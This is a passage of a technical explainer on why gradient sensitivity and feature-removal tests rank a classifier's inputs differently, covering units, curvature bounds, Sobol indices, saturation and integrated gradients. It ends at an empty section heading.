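# Why gradient sensitivity and feature removal rank a classifier's inputs differently

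## What do a gradient and a removal test each measure?

Feature importance methods score how much each input matters to a trained machine-learning model. A hospital might use one to check that a scan classifier relies on the tumour and not on a label in the corner of the image. Two simple methods dominate. One computes a gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes when an input is changed very slightly. The other, called removal or ablation, takes the input away and measures how much the output changes. The two methods often rank the same model's inputs differently, but neither ranking is necessarily wrong, because they compute different quantities.

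### Scores, probabilities and margins

A classifier is a function that sorts things into classes. Its input is a list of numbers called features, such as pixel brightnesses or the columns of a patient's record. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, and the parameters then stay fixed.

The classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, and the decision flips when the margin reaches zero.

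Suppose a network scores a photograph 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat". The softmax gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%, and the margin between the top two scores is 2. If a change to the photograph adds 10 to all three scores, the score for "dog" triples, but the probabilities and the margin stay the same. An importance method's results can therefore depend on which of these outputs it measures.

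### The gradient

Let f(x) stand for the chosen output at input x, and xᵢ for the value of feature i. The gradient sensitivity of feature i at that input is the size of the partial derivative:

gᵢ(x) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|, with every other feature held still.

If gᵢ is 4, raising xᵢ by 0.001 changes the output by about 0.004. This ratio applies very close to x and may not hold for larger steps.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the gradient of the class probability to explain single classifications. For images, the standard reference is *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. They began with a linear score, a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, in which the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights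 of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass computes them all. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour channels. They interpreted a large value as a sign that a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot.

A signed derivative shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, but taking the absolute value removes that information. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left plain saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

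All of this is local: it concerns one prediction. A global version averages over a dataset of N examples:

Gᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ gᵢ(xₙ).

The absolute value is taken before averaging because a feature with slope +3 on half the examples and −3 on the other half would otherwise score zero. Many analysts square the derivatives instead, which gives more weight to steep regions. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) gives both forms. Any single average can still hide a feature that has a strong effect in one small region and none elsewhere, so *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2025) computes a family of averages from the mean to the maximum.

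The average absolute gradient is still used, and not only for inputs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies it to components inside a model, extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks internal activity into separate parts). The paper takes the gradient of the score for "True" minus the score for "False". With only two choices, this difference is either the margin or its negative.

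### Removal

Most classifiers cannot run with a blank in the input, so something has to fill the slot. With r as the replacement value, the local ablation effect is

Δᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by r).

Removing a feature lowers the output if Δᵢ is positive and raises it if Δᵢ is negative. Ancona and colleagues set r to zero and remove one feature at a time. Other choices of r can give different rankings.

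Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced occlusion, the best-known removal test for images. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for each position, the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most probable label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view. A derivative at the original photograph cannot show by itself that fully covering the face would change the decision. However, the square covers many pixels at once, and its size affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues varied the patch size, the main subject stood out only with the larger patches.

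Permutation importance is the usual global counterpart. It goes back to 2001 and to Breiman, in *Random Forests*, a work on classifiers made of many decision trees that vote. Breiman took examples that a tree had not trained on, shuffled the values of one variable among them, ran them through again and recorded the rise in the error rate. Each example keeps its other features but receives somebody else's value for the shuffled one. With L as the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and yₙ as the true label of example n, the measure is

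PIᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ [ L(yₙ, f(xₙ with feature i shuffled)) − L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ].

One of Breiman's datasets recorded how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, and the forest predicted each member's party from those votes. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that received only the fourth vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as that of a forest that received all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define this measure for any fixed model, not only trees, and call it "model reliance". They prefer to express it as a ratio of the two losses rather than a difference. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles.

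Retrained removal goes further and trains a second model, f₋ᵢ, on data that never contained the feature:

RRᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ [ L(yₙ, f₋ᵢ(xₙ without feature i)) − L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ].

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed this under the name leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, and *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) still defines it the same way. Fisher and colleagues object that a number computed from two models does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models share a training algorithm. The objection seems right for explaining a particular classifier already in use, but retraining comes closer to the real choice when someone is deciding whether to keep collecting a measurement.

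The Shapley value, from game theory, is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added one at a time. In each order, feature i contributes v(S with i added) − v(S), where S is the set of features added before i and v(S) is the output of a model that has only the features in S. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) defines v(S) as the model's performance instead.

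### Five things that change at once

People often compare the two approaches by putting a gradient map for one prediction beside a permutation chart for the whole dataset. The map and the chart differ in much more than whether a feature is nudged or removed.

| | Gradient at one input | Removal at one input | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the step | Vanishingly small | From the actual value to the replacement | From the actual value to another example's |
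| Scope | One prediction | One prediction | A whole dataset |
| Units of the result | Output per unit of the feature | Output | Loss or error rate |
| Replacement value | None | Zero, the mean, a grey patch, a blur | Values drawn from other examples |
| Quantity watched | Score, probability or margin | Score, probability or margin | Loss, error rate or accuracy |

The first and last columns differ in all five rows, so a mismatch between the two rankings could come from any of these differences or from several together, and the rankings alone do not show which. A cleaner test uses the same examples and the same margin for both measures, and multiplies each feature's gradient by the distance that removal will move that feature, so that only the size of the step differs.

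Researchers have drawn up similar inventories. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 removal methods by three independent choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) extends the exercise to gradient methods and concludes that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. Sarpong and Commey want those assumptions reported along with the ranking.

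Simonyan and colleagues wanted images that concentrated on one class, so they used that class's raw score instead of its probability, which can rise merely because other classes' scores fall. But a feature that raises every class's score by the same amount has a large score gradient and no effect on the decision, so the margin is better for questions about decisions.

With two classes, the gradients of the probability and the margin (the difference between the two scores) rank features in the same order at any single input. If P is the probability of one class, its derivative with respect to a feature is P(1 − P) times the derivative of the margin, and that factor is the same for every feature. Averages of the two gradients over a dataset can rank features differently, because the factor varies between examples. It is 0.25 where the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 where it is 99% sure,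 so an average of probability gradients weights the undecided example about 25 times as heavily.

Accuracy changes only when a decision flips, so its derivative with respect to a feature is zero almost everywhere and its gradient is not useful. Anyone who compares gradients with drops in accuracy is therefore comparing measurements of two different quantities. A removal test can use accuracy, but the results are noisier. Breiman's first version of the test measured misclassification. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the documentation for a commercial random-forest program, Breiman and a co-author withdrew that choice in 2003 because it was too volatile when there are many variables. They recommended using a margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. Because this margin starts from the true class rather than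 the chosen one, it is negative when the forest is wrong.

The terms for these methods are also used inconsistently. Zeiler and Fergus call their occlusion test a "sensitivity analysis", although it removes whole regions. Ancona and colleagues call occlusion "global" even when it explains a single prediction, because it compares the input with a distant reference point. Most other writers, including Covert and colleagues, use "global" only for behaviour across a dataset. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reserves "ablation" for methods that measure how well a feature predicts, classes perturbations of the output as "sensitivity", and on that basis presents its own method as the only local one in the ablation tradition. That claim looks too strong even under these definitions, because the inventory by Covert and colleagues includes CXPlain, which sets a feature to zero and measures the effect on the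 loss for an individual prediction.

### A disagreement that is only about units

Take a model with two features and no complications:

f = 4a + b.

The gradient is 4 for a and 1 for b at every input, so gradient sensitivity ranks a first. Across the data, a typically varies by 0.1 and b by 2. Removing a feature typically changes its value by that amount, which changes the output by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for a and 1 × 2 = 2 for b. Removal therefore ranks b first, with five times the effect of a.

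Both rankings are correct. They differ even for this simple model because the gradient measures change per unit of a feature, and one unit is a much larger change for a than for b, relative to how much each usually varies. If a is a length in metres, converting it to centimetres turns the same model into f = 0.04a + b. The predictions stay the same, but the gradient of a drops from 4 to 0.04, so b now ranks first by gradient. The removal effect of a is still 0.4, because a now varies by 10 and 0.04 × 10 = 0.4.

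Multiplying each gradient by the feature's displacement, the difference between its actual value and its replacement, therefore gives the same scores as removal here, 0.4 and 2. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with an example in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has the larger gradient, so the next dollar should go there. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

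Permutation importance already accounts for the displacement. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that for a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, a feature's expected permutation importance is twice its squared slope times the sum of its squared deviations from the mean. Features therefore rank by the size of their slope times their spread. If 0.1 and 2 are the standard deviations of a and b, the expected rise in loss per example is 2 × 16 × 0.01 = 0.32 for a and 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 for b. The rise for b is 25 times the rise for a, which is the square of the factor of five that removal gave.

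Engineers and biologists who use derivatives to study simulations have long had a way to correct for the units of the inputs. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) lists the raw derivative beside a version multiplied by the standard deviation of the input and divided by that of the output. Only the multiplication can change the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every feature. The problem is mild for photographs, where all pixels share one brightness scale. It is acute for tables with columns such as age in years and income in pounds, where a gradient ranking of the unscaled columns mostly reflects the choice of units.

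Scaling the gradient by the input's standard deviation matches removal only in the typical case. For a particular prediction, the effect of removal depends on how far the input's value is from its replacement. If a is 0.1 from its replacement and b is only 0.2 from its own, removing a changes the output by 0.4 and removing b changes it by 0.2, so a ranks first after all.

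## When must the two rankings agree?

In a linear model, a feature's gradient times its displacement equals its removal effect, because the slope is the same at every value of the feature. In other models, the slope changes between the replacement value and the actual value. The removal effect depends on the average slope over that range, while the gradient is the slope at the actual value. If the slope changes little enough over the range, the two rankings must agree once each gradient is multiplied by its displacement.

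### Removal as an average gradient

Let dᵢ = xᵢ − r be the displacement of feature i. With every other feature held still,

Δᵢ(x) = dᵢ × (the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ as feature i moves from r to xᵢ).

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to one feature. Ancona and colleagues write removal in this form for a replacement value of zero. The effect of removing the feature is like the distance covered on a car journey, which equals the average speed times the time taken. The gradient at the input is like the speed on arrival.

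Take f = a², with a at 3 and a replacement value of 0. The gradient at 3 is 6, so multiplying it by the displacement predicts a removal effect of 18. But the slope rises steadily from 0 to 6 and averages 3, so the true effect is 3 × 3 = 9. (Integrated gradients also averages slopes, but it moves all the features together, so its scores usually differ from those of removal.)

The identity requires an output without jumps. Most neural networks meet this condition, including those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of such a network has kinks but no jumps. A forest of decision trees does not meet the condition. Its output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no ranking of the inputs, even though shuffling one vote tripled the error of Breiman's forest.

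### How much curvature the ranking can tolerate

The second derivative, or curvature, measures how fast the slope changes. Taylor's theorem expresses the removal effect as the gradient's prediction plus a correction for curvature:

Δᵢ(x) = dᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) − ½ dᵢ² × hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the second derivative with respect to feature i at some point between r and xᵢ. Suppose that these second derivatives never exceed M in size while features i and j move. The removal effect of i then has a size of at least |gᵢdᵢ| − Mdᵢ²/2, and that of j has a size of at most |gⱼdⱼ| + Mdⱼ²/2. Feature i must therefore rank above feature j by removal whenever

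|gᵢdᵢ| − |gⱼdⱼ| > M(dᵢ² + dⱼ²)/2.

For example, let f = a² + a + 3b − b², with both features at 1. The gradients are 3 for a and 1 for b, and both second derivatives have size 2. The outcome depends on the replacement value:

| Replacement value for both | Left side of the condition | Right side | Removal effect of a | Removal effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
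| −0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

With a replacement value of 0.5, the condition holds and a ranks first by both measures. At 0, the two sides of the condition are equal and the features tie under removal, so no smaller threshold would guarantee agreement. At −0.5, the condition fails and removal ranks b first. The left side grows in proportion to the distance between the replacement value and the actual one, while the right side grows with the square of that distance, so the rankings are more likely to agree when the two values are close.

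When features are removed one at a time, only the function's curvature in the removed feature matters. The function f = ab is a straight line in a for any fixed b, and in b for any fixed a, so the gradient times the displacement gives the effect of each single removal exactly. These scores can still fail to predict the effect of removing several features at once. If a and b are both 1 and the replacement value is 0, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two scores add up to 2, but removing both lowers the output by only 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the attribution methods they compare, including single-feature removal and gradient times input, correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model is linear. One of their trained models, a shallow network that classified the sentiment of film reviews, was close to linear, and all the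 methods gave equivalent results on it.

In a ReLU network, the slope jumps at each kink, so no finite M exists for a path that crosses one, but bounds on the slope itself still work. Suppose the slope for feature i keeps one sign along its path and is always at least c in size, while the slope for feature j is never more than C in size. The average-gradient identity then implies a removal effect of at least c|dᵢ| for i and at most C|dⱼ| for j, so i has the larger removal effect if c|dᵢ| > C|dⱼ|.

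These guarantees are of limited use as a practical check, because finding M or c requires examining the model along a feature's whole path, while the removal test needs only one extra run of the model. They are more useful for explaining why we can expect the rankings to agree when the displacements are short, the slopes are steady, or one feature scores much higher than the other.

A related result covers a broad family of attribution methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method that meets three conditions:

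- completeness: the features' scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at a reference input;
- sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output scores zero (a different meaning from gradient sensitivity);
- linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each model.

They prove that the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the displacement from the reference input, plus a remainder. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the remainder is no larger than LDM/2, where D is the number of features, M is now the largest curvature of the model in any direction, and L measures how strongly the scores respond to small changes in the model. For a linear model, M is zero, so the remainder is also zero.

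Integrated gradients meets the three conditions, but removing one feature at a time does not, because its scores need not add up to the total change (as with f = ab). The theorem therefore does not directly apply to ablation. The bound is also loose for images. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 input values, so M would have to be tiny for the remainder to be small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but finer smoothing makes the kinks more sharply curved, so the bound grows without limit. They warn that any method meeting all three conditions may share the known faults of gradient times input, and they conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive but linearity is a reasonable requirement.

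### From one prediction to a whole dataset

Engineers have studied the same question for computer simulations, where a single run can be slow and testing every input is expensive. They usually average the squared gradient over the data:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²],

where E stands for the average. They compare it with the total Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that involves a feature, either alone or in combination with others. To compute the index, hold all the other features fixed, let feature i vary over its usual values, and take the variance of the output. Then average this variance over the settings of the other features and divide by the output's total variance:

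Sᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except i)] / Var(f).

This index is a removal measure. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, give a formula that links it to shuffling when the features are statistically independent:

E[(f(x) − f(x with feature i shuffled))²] = 2 × Var(f) × Sᵢ.

The factor of 2 arises because the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is, on average, twice the variance. Permutation importance with squared-error loss has the same value if the model predicts the true average label at every input. In general it differs, because permutation importance measures the rise in the loss, while the Sobol index measures how far the output moves, whether or not it moves towards the label.

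The mean squared gradient limits how large the index can be:

Sᵢ ≤ Cᵢ × νᵢ / Var(f).

The limit comes from the Poincaré inequality, which uses the size of a function's slope to bound how far the function strays from its average. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) explains the proof, which applies the inequality to feature i with the other features fixed, then averages over the others. The constant Cᵢ depends on the distribution of feature i. The features must be independent, so that this distribution stays the same whatever values the others take. Pixels and table columns are rarely independent, and correlated features also cause separate problems for removal. The identity and the rank guarantee for a single prediction do not require independence.

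For a normally distributed feature with standard deviation σ, the constant is σ². For a feature spread evenly between A and B, it is (B − A)²/π², or about 1.22 times the feature's variance. No smaller constant works in either case. Roustant and colleagues give an example in which the bound is exact. If f is the sum of two independent standard normal features, each feature has a mean squared gradient of 1, the output has a variance of 2, and both the bound and the index are ½.

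The constant also corrects for units, as the displacement does for a single prediction. Lamboni and colleagues tested this on a simple model of a river flooding over a dyke, with eight inputs. Six of them are shown here:

| Input | Total Sobol index | Mean squared gradient | Upper bound on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.353 | 0.0000013 | 2.81 |
| Dyke height | 0.276 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
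| Downstream river level | 0.186 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Friction coefficient | 0.139 | 0.0033 | 0.20 |
| Bank level | 0.036 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Upstream river level | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

River flow has the most influence on flooding, but its mean squared gradient is the second smallest of the eight inputs. The flow varies between 500 and 3,000 cubic metres per second, so one extra cubic metre per second makes almost no difference. Dyke height and bank level have the same mean squared gradient, but dyke height varies more and its index is nearly eight times as large. Multiplying each mean squared gradient by the input's constant puts river flow first and picks out the correct top four, although dyke height and downstream level swap places. The bound for river flow is still useless as an estimate because it exceeds 1, the largest possible share of the variance.

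### Small gradients are informative, large ones are not

The bound guarantees that a feature with a small enough mean squared gradient also has a small removal effect. If the mean squared gradient is large, the removal effect may be large or close to zero. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, therefore recommend the measure mainly for finding unimportant inputs. They note that its ranking of important inputs resembles the Sobol ranking for linear and nearly linear models but can be very different for highly non-linear models.

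A small ripple is enough to separate the two. Take

f = b + 0.01 sin(200a),

with a and b independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gradient of b is always 1. The gradient of a is 2 cos(200a), which reaches 2, because the ripple is shallow but very tightly packed. However, the sine only varies between −1 and 1, so no change to a can move the output by more than 0.02.

The mean squared gradient is about 2 for a and 1 for b, so the gradient ranks a first. The total Sobol index is about 0.0006 for a and 0.9994 for b, so removal ranks b first by a factor of nearly 1,700. The features have the same units and spread, so scaling cannot explain the difference. The upper bound for a is about 2.4, which is too loose to be informative.

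Lamboni and colleagues found the same pattern in a standard test function with 20 inputs. Ten had almost no influence, and their bounds were all at most 0.014. One influential input had a total index of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98, which is 48 times the index. They suspect the cause is that input's distribution, which sometimes produces extreme values where the function is very steep. A few such values can dominate an average of squares.

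A small gradient can also limit how many of a classifier's decisions change when a feature is shuffled. Let f be the difference between the scores of two classes, so the margin is |f|. Shuffling a feature can flip a decision only if it changes f by at least the margin. The mean squared change in f is at most 2Cᵢνᵢ, so at most a fraction 2Cᵢνᵢ/m² of examples can have a margin of at least m and flip. For a standard normal feature with a mean squared gradient of 0.01, at most 2% of examples can have a margin of 1 or more and flip. Examples with smaller margins may flip more often.

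The gradient has to be small everywhere in the feature's range, including the gaps between data points. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a feature that takes values only between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A function can stay at 0 over the lower range, rise to 1 in the gap, and stay at 1 over the upper range. Its gradient is zero at every data point, although the feature completely determines the output, so no Poincaré constant exists for this distribution. Yes-or-no columns have the same problem because they take only the values 0 and 1.

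The gradient at a single input doesn't limit how much removing a feature can change the output, even if the gradient is exactly zero. For example, if f = k(a − 1)², with a at 1 and a replacement value of 0, the gradient is zero for any k, but removing a changes the output by k, which can be arbitrarily large. Saturation produces the same mismatch in trained networks.

### When a large gradient does count

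A large gradient is informative if it keeps pointing the same way. The ripple has almost no effect because its upward and downward slopes cancel. Averaging the gradient with its sign, instead of squaring it, detects this. Let wᵢ be the signed average. For a normally distributed feature, measured from its mean, the results collected by Kucherenko and Iooss give a lower limit as well as an upper one:

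σᵢ²wᵢ² ≤ Var(f) × Sᵢ ≤ σᵢ²νᵢ.

The gap between the limits is σᵢ² times the variance of the gradient across the data. The limits are equal if the gradient is constant. If it changes sign as often as the ripple does, the lower limit is close to zero, so the removal effect can be almost anything below the upper limit.

This gives a rank guarantee for a whole dataset. If σᵢ²wᵢ² is larger than σⱼ²νⱼ, then feature i must have a larger total Sobol index than feature j. Suppose that both features have a standard deviation of 1, the gradient of i averages 2, and the mean squared gradient of j is 3. Since 2² = 4 is more than 3, feature i ranks above feature j by removal. An analyst can estimate both averages from gradients at sampled inputs, without the search for the largest curvature that the guarantee for a single prediction needs. The features must be independent and normally distributed. *Sensitivity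 Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss, 2019) derives lower limits from derivatives for a much wider range of distributions.

Other work has tightened the upper bound by giving some parts of a feature's range more weight than others. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kucherenko and Iooss describe a version that multiplies the squared gradient by x(1 − x)/2 before averaging. For a linear function of such a feature, this weighted bound is exact, while the ordinary bound is 22% too high. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) takes a similar approach and gives a bound that equals the total index for a particular class of functions, and so ranks their inputs correctly.

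In *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024) choose the weights to suit the model. They estimate how the output changes on average as one feature varies, and build the weights from that curve if it steadily rises or falls. On a flood model, their bounds were clearly closer to the true indices than the unweighted ones. Weighting also gives bounds for some distributions with frequent extreme values, where the ordinary inequality fails. Weighting helps little with the ripple, which is equally steep across the whole range. The weight x(1 − x)/2 lowers the bound for a from about 2.4 to 2.0, but the true index is 0.0006.

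*On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) relaxes the assumption of independence by allowing features to depend on one another within a group, as long as the groups are independent of each other. In a flood model with dependent inputs, the method gave more accurate estimates than earlier bounds based on the unweighted inequality. It still requires dividing the features into independent groups, which is difficult for a photograph because neighbouring pixels are related across the whole image.

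## Why can an input the decision depends on have almost no gradient?

The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature. If the output has already levelled off, the gradient is close to zero, even when the feature's value accounts for most of the output. This effect, called saturation, can reverse the ranking of two features that have the same units and the same displacement.

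### Saturation in a model with two features

Take

f = 1 − exp(−5a) + 0.1b,

with both features at 1 and a replacement value of 0. Suppose that the classifier chooses the first of two classes if f is above 0.5. Here f is 1.093, so it chooses the first class.

The slope for a is 5 exp(−5a), which is about 0.034 at a = 1, and the slope for b is 0.1 everywhere. The gradient therefore ranks b first, with a slope about three times as large as a's. But setting a to zero lowers f by 0.993 and flips the decision, while setting b to zero lowers f by only 0.1 and doesn't flip it. Removal therefore ranks a first, with a drop in f about ten times as large as b's. Multiplying each gradient by its input's displacement doesn't change the gradient ranking, because both displacements are 1.

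| Value of a | Output due to a | Slope for a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.410 |
| 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

Nearly two-thirds of the rise comes from the first fifth of the range. The removal effect depends on the average slope over the whole range, which is 0.993, while the gradient is the slope in the last row. At an input with a = 0.5, the gradient would rank a first. The gradient at a = 1 still correctly predicts the effect of small changes, because raising b slightly would increase f by more than raising a by the same amount.

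### Other flat regions in real networks

A ReLU has a slope of zero for any negative input, so no gradient passes back through it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises with x from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x because the ReLU's input is negative. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

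Max-pooling, which is common in image networks, keeps only the largest value in a small group, so only that value has a gradient. In max(3, 5 − x) with x = 4, the second entry is 1, so the output is 3 and x has zero gradient. Setting x to 0 raises both the second entry and the output to 5.

A threshold function is nearly flat far from the threshold on either side, so its gradient there is almost zero. Suppose a model checks whether someone is over 18 with the smooth step 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 18))). At age 40 the slope is about 0.0000000003, but replacing the age with 0 takes the output from almost 1 to almost 0. The tanh function, common in older language networks, has the same flat ends. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) varied how strongly such a network saturated. When its internal values were close to tanh(8), which differs from 1 by about two ten-millionths, the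 gradient times the input was zero for every symbol.

Softmax attention can also be flat. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, an attention layer computes a score for each word it could draw on, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a word's weight is s, the slope of that weight with respect to the word's own score is s(1 − s). With only two words whose scores differ by 8, the higher-scoring word has a weight of 0.9997 and a slope of 0.0003. Lowering its score by 8 would reduce its weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003.

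*AtP* (2024), a method for finding which components inside a language model affect its output, corrects for saturation by computing the actual change in the attention weight and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient of an attention score can also vanish when the lost weight would shift to another word with nearly the same effect on the output. This happens because of redundancy rather than saturation, and removing the word may then change the output little as well.

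In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan tested how common saturation was in GoogleNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They took 30 random photographs and brightened each from black to its actual level. The probability of the top class levelled off for all 30, in most cases at about 20% of full brightness. The scores before the softmax and the values in the intermediate layers also levelled off.

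The network classified one photograph as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, although most of the pixels with large gradients lay above or to the left of the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well, when training has moved the example far from the decision boundary. This would explain why an accurate model can saturate so widely.

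### A confident softmax shrinks every gradient equally

Gradients of a probability are also small when the classifier is very confident, but with two classes this doesn't change the ranking. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the difference between the two scores multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every input. If f − 0.5 is that difference in the example, p is 0.644 and the factor is 0.229. The gradients become 0.0077 for a and 0.0229 for b, so b's is still three times as large. Adding 5 to the difference makes the classifier 99.6% sure and shrinks both gradients by a further factor of 62, but their ratio stays the same. Using gradients of the scores instead removes this shrinkage but not the saturation of a, which is already present in the scores.

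*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, from The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives an example that combines the two effects. A network classified a photograph as a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961, but multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and adding the results gave only 0.000046. Much of that shortfall comes from the softmax, which scales the gradient by p(1 − p), here 0.000039. Dividing the sum by this factor converts it to the scale of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and gives about 1.2. The log-odds rise from below zero for a black image to about 10 for the photograph, so the sum is still too small by a factor of roughly ten, compared with 20,000 on the probability scale.

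Over a dataset, the varying factor can reverse the ranking. Suppose that a classifier is 99% sure of nine predictions and undecided about a tenth. The score difference has these gradients:

| | Feature a | Feature b | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine confident predictions | 2 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| The undecided prediction | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Average gradient of the score difference | 1.9 | 1.2 | |
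| Average gradient of the probability | 0.043 | 0.084 | |

Input a ranks first by the average gradient of the score difference, but b ranks first by the average gradient of the probability. The undecided prediction supplies 89% of b's average probability gradient, so this average mostly describes cases near the decision boundary. An analyst may want that, but the average is a poor summary of the other 90% of predictions.

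With more than two classes, no single factor links the two gradients. If z stands for a score and c for the chosen class, then

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × Σ p_k (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − ∂z_k/∂xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other classes k. The probability gradient therefore combines the gaps to every rival class, and gives more weight to the likelier rivals. It can rank features differently from the gradient of the chosen class's score even for one prediction. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the same formula holds for the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, a popular method that applies gradients to a network's late layers.

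Researchers disagree about which output to explain. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities. They note that two trained networks can give identical probabilities near an input but have very different score gradients, because adding the same quantity to every score does not change the probabilities. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients vanish when one probability is close to 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, prefer scores, because a probability cannot rise above 1 and a feature's share of it can fall even as the feature's contribution to the score grows. The margin avoids both problems, because anything added to every score cancels out of it and it has no upper limit.

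### Integrated gradients

The main repair for saturation is to average the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. Let r now stand for a whole reference input, such as a black image, with rᵢ as its value for feature i. Integrated gradients assigns feature i the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together in a straight line from the reference to the actual input. At each point, the rate at which f changes is the sum of each feature's slope times its displacement. Adding up those changes along the path gives the total change, so integrated gradients has the completeness property:

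Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(r).

In the worked example with a reference of 0, the attributions are 0.993 for a and 0.1 for b, which add up to 1.093, the full change in f. They match the removal effects exactly because f is the sum of one term in a and another in b.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 points, which they found was usually enough to come within 5%. If each step uses the gradient at its end, 20 points give an attribution of 0.874 for a, which is 12% too low, and 50 points give 0.944. Such errors are easy to spot because the attributions don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires.

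Correcting for saturation is not always necessary. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input on a handwritten-digit classifier, which suggests that saturation was uncommon there.

### The choice of reference and path

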